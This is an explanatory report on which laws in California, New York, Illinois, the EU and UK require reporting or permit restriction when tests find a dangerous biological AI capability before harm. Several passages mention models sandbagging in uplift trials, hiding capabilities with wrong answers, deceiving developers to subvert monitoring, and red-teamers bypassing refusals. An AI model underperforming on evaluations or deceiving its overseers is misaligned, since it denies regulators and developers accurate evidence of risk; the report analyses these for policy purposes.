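# When a dangerous AI capability is found before any harm: who must be told and who may act in the US, EU and UK

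## What counts as a dangerous capability finding, and how laws respond to one

A dangerous capability finding is a test result or assessment, made before any harm has happened, showing that an artificial intelligence (AI) model could materially help someone cause severe harm. The usual example is biological. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn a lot of biology in training, and the knowledge that helps a student grow cells or a company design a vaccine overlaps with what someone would need to make a pathogen. Developers, outside evaluators and government institutes therefore test the most capable models, which the industry calls frontier models, for such abilities.

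One of these tests may give a worrying result before anyone has been harmed, and possibly before the model is on sale. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom differ on whether the developer must then tell a government and whether a government may hold the model back. Some of the American state law takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

### How evaluators make a finding

Evaluators want to know a model's uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with only the other tools they already have. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as the gain over public tools alone (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Much of the sensitive material is already available in libraries and through search engines, so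 a model that recites a textbook adds little, while one that can find the mistake in a failed experiment may add a lot.

The easiest evidence to gather comes from question sets. Specialists write difficult problems, and evaluators compare the model's score with that of human experts. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory-troubleshooting questions. The leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own fields scored 22.1%. Frontier models have since reached about 52%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 already outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions from their own specialties. But a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) wrote that it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a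 model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

In red-teaming, testers act as attackers. They question the model at length, often trying to get round its refusals, and experts judge its answers. Gupta and colleagues value the method for proving that a dangerous capability exists, but argue that it gives no stable basis for judging whether the model would help non-experts in general. If a skilled tester extracts one alarming answer, that does not show that an ordinary user would find it, understand it, or do better with it than with a search engine.

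A controlled trial comes closest to measuring uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, give both groups the same tasks, and have assessors grade the results without knowing which group produced them. These trials are slow and expensive, and very few have involved physical laboratory work.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

The largest public trial of that kind ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had minimal laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and frontier large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running without their usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.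 Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers chose their main measure in advance, which was how many people would complete the three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These rates suggest no uplift, but nine finishers are too few to rule it out. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

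Other measures suggested some benefit from AI. On a task that involved growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. An analysis of all the tasks together, devised after the fact, estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models gave a modest benefit and did not substantially raise completion rates, and they warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

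Part of the explanation may be that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on a joint study by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, which re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly at a planning step that needs only a computer. The joint study found that only 29 went on to use a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, which weakens the view that a lack of manual skill held the novices back. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift, though this is only a forecast.

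### Why the answer is seldom a clean yes or no

In the experiment reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. The samples were small, with ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answering the written questions and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience doing the coding tasks, typically one task each. The difference from the laboratory trial is still large. Both results can be true, so a developer with both must decide which one counts.

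The same experiment can produce different findings depending on the criterion. Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, had 527 non-experts write attack plans on paper in four fields, some with a pre-release frontier model and some with only the internet. Nobody carried out the plans, and experts graded them without knowing which had involved the model. For "material uplift", the team required a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the grading scale, both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to improve an existing plan. For "expert-level instruction", the team required only that experts rate at least 10% of a sample as equal to the teaching of someone with a relevant doctorate. In biology, the model did not meet the criterion for material uplift but met the one for instruction, at 19%. An evaluator could accurately report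 either that the model teaches biology at expert level or that it gives no material uplift in biology.

The choice of baseline can cause similar problems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-person trial, run before launch, in which the developer compared its Beam model with another AI model, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet. The developer found no statistically significant difference and concluded that neither model offers novices material biological uplift. This comparison cannot establish that by itself, because both models might help novices a great deal and to the same degree.

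Uplift trials mostly recruit novices, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that people with some university biology may gain more from a model, because they can ask sharper questions and spot wrong answers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also raises the possibility that newer models detect when they are in an uplift trial and underperform, in which case a reassuring score would understate their capability.

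### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Developers decide by policy what counts as dangerous, because the measurements do not settle it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have each published a safety framework that ties decisions about releasing a model to capability thresholds the company set itself. Gupta and colleagues find that these frameworks are similar in principle but differ substantially in how they define and test the thresholds. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

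Companies have declared such thresholds reached without any attack or accident having occurred. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than it had used for earlier models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists an uplift of 1.82 times in that model's trial and records the chemical and biological threshold as crossed on a precautionary basis, because Anthropic could not rule the capability out from the evidence. OpenAI applied its own "High" rating for biological capability the same year. A legal duty that begins when a test shows a dangerous capability might not bind a company that has only failed to rule one out, even though the company treats both cases the same way.

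A company can also find a problem and fix it internally before release. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, the model gave material uplift only in the radiological field. The developer added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content moderation. When it ran the test again, the model no longer exceeded the criteria.

Anthropic's most recent declaration concerns the pace of AI research rather than weapons. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors filed with the US securities regulator on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that, to meet this threshold, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve, with automated research plausibly responsible for a substantial part of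 it. Anthropic based its determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated 9 November and places that model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Anthropic therefore declared the threshold met without any harm having occurred and without a particular model that met it. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

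### Three ways for law to respond

The most familiar legal response is an incident trigger, a condition met only by a defined event, usually a harmful one. Rules on reporting workplace accidents work this way. An event has a date from which a deadline can run, and people can usually agree on whether it happened. The drawback for biological risk is that a trial in which novices do much better with a model is not an accident, so a developer could hold such a result for months without a reportable event occurring. California, New York and the EU all make some reports depend on defined incidents, and the exact wording of those definitions determines how far they cover events short of injury.

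A capability trigger is a condition that a model's abilities can satisfy without any event or harm. It is meant to apply before anyone is hurt, but lawmakers must specify which ability counts and how much of it. The biology result of Gupta and colleagues shows how difficult this is. Their model would have met a statutory test of expert-level instruction but not one of material uplift over the internet. Lawmakers can avoid the problem by using a stand-in such as the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to measure but reveals little about what a model can do in virology. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach with a broad category, "systemic risk", which covers the large-scale risks that come from the most capable general-purpose models.

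Under executive discretion, the law sets no fixed trigger. A statute gives a government department or head of government a general power, typically over national security or exports, and officials judge case by case whether a model warrants its use. The US order of June 2026 restricting two Anthropic models is an example. Officials can act quickly and need not first agree on a measure of uplift. However, developers cannot tell in advance which findings would prompt officials to act, and the public may also be worse off, since officials are generally free not to act.

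Whatever the trigger, a duty to report is separate from a power to restrict, and a legal system may have one without the other. Receiving a report does not entitle an agency to delay a release or limit who may use the model. Officials may also have the power to restrict a model but no right to be told about the test result that would justify doing so. They then depend on what the developer volunteers, a government tester discovers, or an employee discloses. A developer with a finding therefore needs to establish separately whom it must tell and who can restrict the model.

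Five public bodies recur in those answers:

- The California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives incident reports under California's frontier AI law.
- The US Commerce Department runs export controls and can notify a single company, in an "is-informed letter", that it needs a licence to export a named item.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers.
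- The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models.

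## Reporting duties in the United States

Most reporting duties for AI developers in the United States come from state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three requires a developer to file an incident report solely because its tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Such a result can still trigger other duties, most of which apply only to the largest companies.

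The laws apply to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that has trained only smaller models has no duties under these laws, even if one of them scores highly on a virology test. A specialised model that works only with genetic sequences would probably fall outside the laws too, because the definition covers only models designed for generality of output.

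### Testing a biological finding against California's definition

The full text of SB 53 is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds), or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
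- Harm results from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A controlled trial might show that novices plan the production of a virus far better with an unreleased model than with the internet alone. If nobody has taken the weights, the developer still controls the model, and nobody has been hurt, the categories for stolen weights and loss of control don't apply. Even if someone steals a model that its developer knows to be dangerous, the theft doesn't fall under the stolen-weights category until someone dies or is injured.

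The category for catastrophic harm comes closer to applying. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One listed route is expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon. A strong uplift result could be good evidence of this risk, but the category covers only harm that results when the risk materialises, and the trial has caused none. The wording also leaves some doubt about smaller attacks. If someone poisoned ten people with a model's help, the developer could argue that a risk defined by more than 50 casualties had not materialised.

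Developers may also dispute that a finding reveals a catastrophic risk. The definition excludes risk from information that people can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model, so comparing a model with the internet matters legally as well as scientifically. The model that Gupta and colleagues tested taught biology at expert level but gave no material uplift in the subject. Its developer could cite the lack of uplift to argue that there was no catastrophic risk, while a regulator could cite the quality of the teaching to argue that there was.

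Of California's categories of reportable incident, only the one for deception requires no death, injury or damage. A model that answers a tester's virology questions accurately has deceived nobody, so an ordinary uplift result doesn't fit that category. A result might be reportable if the model gave wrong answers in a biology trial to hide what it could do. Such a trial is not designed to elicit deception, so the exception for evaluations might not apply. The developer would then have to decide whether the model had subverted its monitoring and demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

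### How the definition became narrower

An earlier draft of the bill covered more events. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed a version that counted unauthorised access to a model's weights as an incident even without any injury. Loss of control counted if it damaged property, and deception counted even without evidence of increased catastrophic risk. The committee's September analysis listed amendments that addressed opponents' concerns, including one that reduced certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm".

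Even the July draft had no incident category for a test result. It defined a "dangerous capability", which included the capacity to give expert-level help with a biological weapon, but it used the term to define catastrophic risk, not reportable events. The committee did propose that developers publicly disclose when a model exceeded their capability thresholds and what they had done about it. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, they would also have had to explain why they were releasing it anyway. Neither requirement appears in those terms in the enacted law.

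The September amendments also removed models below the computing threshold from the bill. SB 53 now only encourages developers to report incidents involving those models.

### The 24-hour rule

Under SB 53, a frontier developer that learns a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone must tell an authority within 24 hours. The law does not name a single recipient, so the developer must choose one suited to the nature of the incident, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction.

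SB 53's 24-hour reporting deadline applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger, so an uplift finding alone does not trigger it. For example, a developer might discover that a customer is using its model to prepare a toxin but has not yet hurt anyone. The danger may be immediate, but SB 53 does not require the developer to call the police, because no harm has resulted and the model has not deceived its developer. Most companies presumably would call anyway. The rule has more effect where a model's deception threatens lives, or where an incident has already injured some people and may injure more.

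### Duties that a finding can still set off

A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The office's web page for the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a portal where developers can submit these summaries and incident reports confidentially.

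This summary is the most likely way for a finding about an unreleased model to reach California officials. However, it covers only risk from internal use, a term that SB 53 does not define. An assessment of whether an employee could misuse the model would clearly belong in it, but a trial estimating what the public could do after release might not. A developer that got a worrying result the day after filing one summary could also wait three months to report it in the next.

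A large frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A system card, the safety document that companies often publish with a model, can serve as this report. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic information such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

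Under SB 53, a large developer's transparency report should include a biological finding made before release, at least in summary. The developer may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted information for five years. If it decides not to release the model, it does not have to publish a transparency report. Giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. If an evaluator discovers the capability after launch, the developer does not have to publish a new report until it deploys a new or substantially modified model.

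Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. It describes the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards they apply, and how they review both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. California lets each company choose its own thresholds but can penalise it for ignoring them. If a company commits in its framework to strengthening its safeguards when a model crosses a biological threshold, California can enforce that commitment once a model is found to have crossed it. The same would apply to a promise to notify a government. But the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

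SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model, or about how the developer manages that risk. This limits what a company can say while it keeps a finding private, but does not require it to announce the finding. A developer with strong evidence of biological uplift would risk violating the law if it told customers that its tests had found none. Publishing a reassuring trial while leaving out a worrying one might also be misleading. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Because experts can interpret the same uplift results differently, that exemption may cover many disputes over them.

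### New York's law before and after the amendments

The New York legislature passed a broader RAISE Act in June 2025 (text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). It required large developers to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours to the attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency services division. An incident could be a critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It could also be any of four lesser events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm": autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorised use of the model.

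These lesser events counted even if nobody was hurt, but the June text had no incident category based on capability alone. If authorised testers ran an uplift trial and found a large effect, none of the listed events would have occurred. The closest category was a critical failure of controls. A developer might have had to report that testers had easily broken through a model's refusals and obtained useful weapons instructions. If the testers had deliberately switched off the model's safeguards, their result would not have shown such a failure.

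The June text prohibited large developers from deploying any frontier model whose deployment would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a capability finding could trigger that ban. The ban did not depend on a public release, because "deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, apart from training, evaluation and legal compliance. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction as well as a penalty. A serious biological finding could therefore have supported a case for stopping a model before an attack, although the state would have had to show why the risk was unreasonable. Because a person would carry out such an attack, the state would also have had to meet the text's conditions for harm by another person. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of those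 activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) by the US law firm DWT. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced the earlier provisions with a text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), that is modelled largely on California's SB 53 and contains its four categories of critical safety incident. The amendments removed the ban on deploying a model at unreasonable risk, the attorney general's express power to seek an injunction, and the duty to record tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

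New York kept its shorter deadline, which gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot gain time by delaying a formal decision. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger matches California's. Large developers must also provide the same quarterly summaries, transparency reports and frameworks as in California, but the office must agree to any alternative schedule for the summaries. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

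The office may make rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The Act gives non-exhaustive examples, including information after a critical safety incident and copies of companies' frameworks. The office could plausibly use this power to require prompt notice when a model crosses a biological threshold, though a developer might challenge such a rule as an attempt to restore something the legislature had left out. California's law does not give its Office of Emergency Services comparably broad rulemaking power.

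### What Illinois adds

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same four categories of incident, so a finding of uplift alone does not trigger its reporting duty, for the same reasons. A frontier developer must report an incident within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it has occurred. The report goes to the state attorney general and to a single agency called the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The 24-hour rule, the ban on false statements and the summaries of internal-use risk follow the Californian model.

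The main addition is an annual independent audit, which begins in 2028 along with the duty to publish a framework. Auditors must have access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, so they might see a biological result that the public version of a transparency report leaves out. However, they check only whether the company has complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements, not whether the model is too dangerous to release. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it and send that copy to the agency and the attorney general.

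### Penalties, confidentiality and powers to act

New York's original text set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments reduced these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. California's legislature had made a similar cut, from $10 million to $1 million, before passing SB 53. The firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same maximums for Illinois as for New York.

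| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
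| Imminent danger from an incident | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Bare uplift finding reportable as an incident | No | No | No |

In each state, the attorney general seeks these penalties, which cover failures to report or publish, false statements, and breaches of a company's own framework. The penalty clauses in California and New York refer only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but those clauses set no fine for failing to.

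California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from their public records laws. Officials will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, in annual reports due from 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. California and Illinois protect some employees who report catastrophic risks.

The state laws differ on what information officials may share with other parts of government. California's office and attorney general may send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or relevant state agencies. The clause does not mention summaries of internal-use risk, which the office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. Illinois's sharing clause also covers incident reports but not the summaries, while New York's office may share both. If a summary revealed a serious biological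 capability, New York officials would therefore have the clearest authority to alert a federal agency.

No recipient in the three states may order a developer to delay, change or withdraw a model because of a report's contents. The agencies can review reports, and New York's office can also write reporting rules. The attorneys general can sue for penalties under these laws only when a company breaks a rule, and properly disclosing an alarming capability does not break one. In 2024, California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

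New York and Illinois bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment towards the regulator's costs. This works more like a registration requirement than a licence, because the statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and neither law lists a model's capabilities as a ground for rejecting it. The penalty for operating without a current statement is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs.

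### The federal position

The federal government briefly required some AI developers to report test results even if no incident had occurred. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of the most powerful models. These companies had to provide the results of their red-team tests, whether or not the tests found a danger. The requirement covered any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

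The order initially used the same threshold of 10^26 operations that the states later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, so the order could cover specialised biology models that the state laws probably miss. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to require the reports every quarter. It had not issued a final version when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposal went no further.

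No general federal duty has replaced it, so a developer does not have to tell the Commerce Department or any other federal agency about a biological finding simply because of what the test showed. Companies that share results with CAISI, the federal testing centre, do so by agreement. Contracts or orders addressed to particular companies can create narrower obligations, and bills in Congress would create wider ones. Securities law can also require a company to disclose risks that are material to investors, but it does not provide a system for warning public health or security officials.

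Each of the three state laws lets developers meet its incident-reporting requirements by following a future federal standard, if state officials designate that standard as at least substantially equivalent. Illinois would also require the standard to include independent audits. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The contract exception could matter if a testing agreement contained firm confidentiality terms.

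The Trump administration has also sought to limit state regulation without first creating a federal reporting duty. According to DWT, an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the California and New York laws may be prime targets. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute, so developers must comply with SB 53 now and with the other two laws from 1 January 2027, unless Congress or a court intervenes.

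## Reporting duties in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, as under the American state laws, a biological finding that has harmed nobody is not a reportable incident. But the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce their models' risks. Most of these developers have signed a code of practice under which they report the results to the AI Office, so a finding should normally reach the regulator by about the time the model goes on sale in the EU.

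The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models that were on the EU market before the rules applied have until 2 August 2027 to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the main changes: later deadlines for many high-risk AI systems, new prohibitions, a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. None of these changes affects when a developer must report a dangerous capability. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the additions and deletions in the text of the Act.

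### Which models the systemic-risk rules cover

The Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's copy of the Act's definitions, defines systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. A new model might therefore fall outside the category even if it could help an attacker as much as a model that qualified two years earlier.

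Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice expected only 5 to 15 companies to have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

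Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once a model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask them to estimate the total before the main training run. The notice may therefore be due before there is a model to test. It must state the amount of computing and explain the estimate, but need not include test results. At present only computing thresholds trigger the notice, so finding a dangerous biological capability does not.

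A developer may argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. It should then provide actual or forecast benchmark results. It cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. The developer must continue to meet its other duties while the Commission decides.

A capability finding could itself bring a model under the rules if it led the Commission to designate the model. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools, according to the European Commission. A small model that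 excelled only at virology might not qualify. Article 52 does not require the developer to send the Commission the result that would justify designating its model.

Some dangerous models probably fall outside these rules. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text, unless it can do only a narrow set of tasks. A model that works only with genetic sequences would probably not count. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model also does not usually take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for a developer that puts a model on the market. The Commission's guidelines treat fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator that the company has become a provider, but a team might add dangerous biological knowledge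 with far less.

### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55, the European Union's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires these developers to:

- evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (Article 55(1)(a));
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use (Article 55(1)(b));
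- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay" (Article 55(1)(c));
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity (Article 55(1)(d)).

Under the evaluation duty, a developer cannot lawfully avoid a worrying result by declining to look for systemic risks. Once it has such a result, it must assess and mitigate the risk even if nobody has tried to misuse the model, because that duty covers possible risks. Finding a dangerous capability can therefore oblige the developer to act, but only the duty on serious incidents expressly requires it to tell the AI Office anything.

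### Why a finding is not a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm. These are:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

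Because the definition covers incidents that lead to harm "indirectly", a death could count if someone killed a person with a poison made on a model's advice. But there must still be a death or another of the listed harms, and an uplift trial leads to none of them. A model that answers virology questions correctly is not obviously malfunctioning either. Article 3(61) supports the reading that actual harm is required, because it defines a "widespread infringement" to include conduct that "has harmed or is likely to harm" people's collective interests, while the definition of a serious incident doesn't include likely harm.

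The definition refers to AI systems, the products built on models, but the AI Office applies it to the models as well. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the AI Office also treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, including the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. A developer whose dangerous model was stolen would therefore have to report the theft in the EU straight away, whereas California's stolen-weights category applies only after a death or injury. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Draft guidance on incident reporting from the European Commission (2025) doesn't clarify the point, because it covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes incidents under Article 55.

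### How the finding reaches the AI Office

Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document the European Commission published in July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a developer to report its risk assessment even if no incident has occurred.

A signatory first writes a safety framework that explains how it will judge and reduce systemic risks (Measure 1.1). The framework must include the signatory's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy (Measure 1.4), so it may learn that a signatory expects a more dangerous model before any test confirms the danger.

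The signatory must then assess certain named risks for every model the chapter covers. The first listed in Appendix 1.4 are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations, such as human uplift studies. Evaluators must also try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as a realistic attacker would (Appendix 3.2), so a test in which the model simply refuses to answer would not be enough.

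Under Measure 4.1, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For biological risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that understated the model's abilities. As in California, the company sets its own thresholds.

Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and, where necessary, restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. This applies to development and internal use as well as sale, so a serious enough finding could oblige a signatory to pause work on an unreleased model. The company makes that decision without needing the AI Office's approval.

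The company reports the finding to the AI Office in its Safety and Security Model Report, due by the time it places the model on the EU market (Measure 7.7). The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). It must include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation (Measure 7.3). It must also include available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements (Measure 7.4).

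A company that had since fixed the problem by retraining the model, as the developer in the trial by Gupta and colleagues did, probably could not leave the finding out of the report. The Code requires the report to compare the risks with safeguards in place against those of the model at its full capability. Its definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, so the earlier result would be relevant.

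A finding can still reach the AI Office late or incomplete. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must justify accepting the risks but need not include the test results. A signatory may also redact whatever its national security laws require, so an American company might have to withhold a result that the US government had classified.

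### When the company learns something after release

Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Examples include a material change in the model's capabilities and developments suggesting that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. The second example would cover an outside laboratory's discovery, months after launch, that a model can find mistakes in failed virology experiments when its developer thought it could not. It might also cover a "near miss", which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

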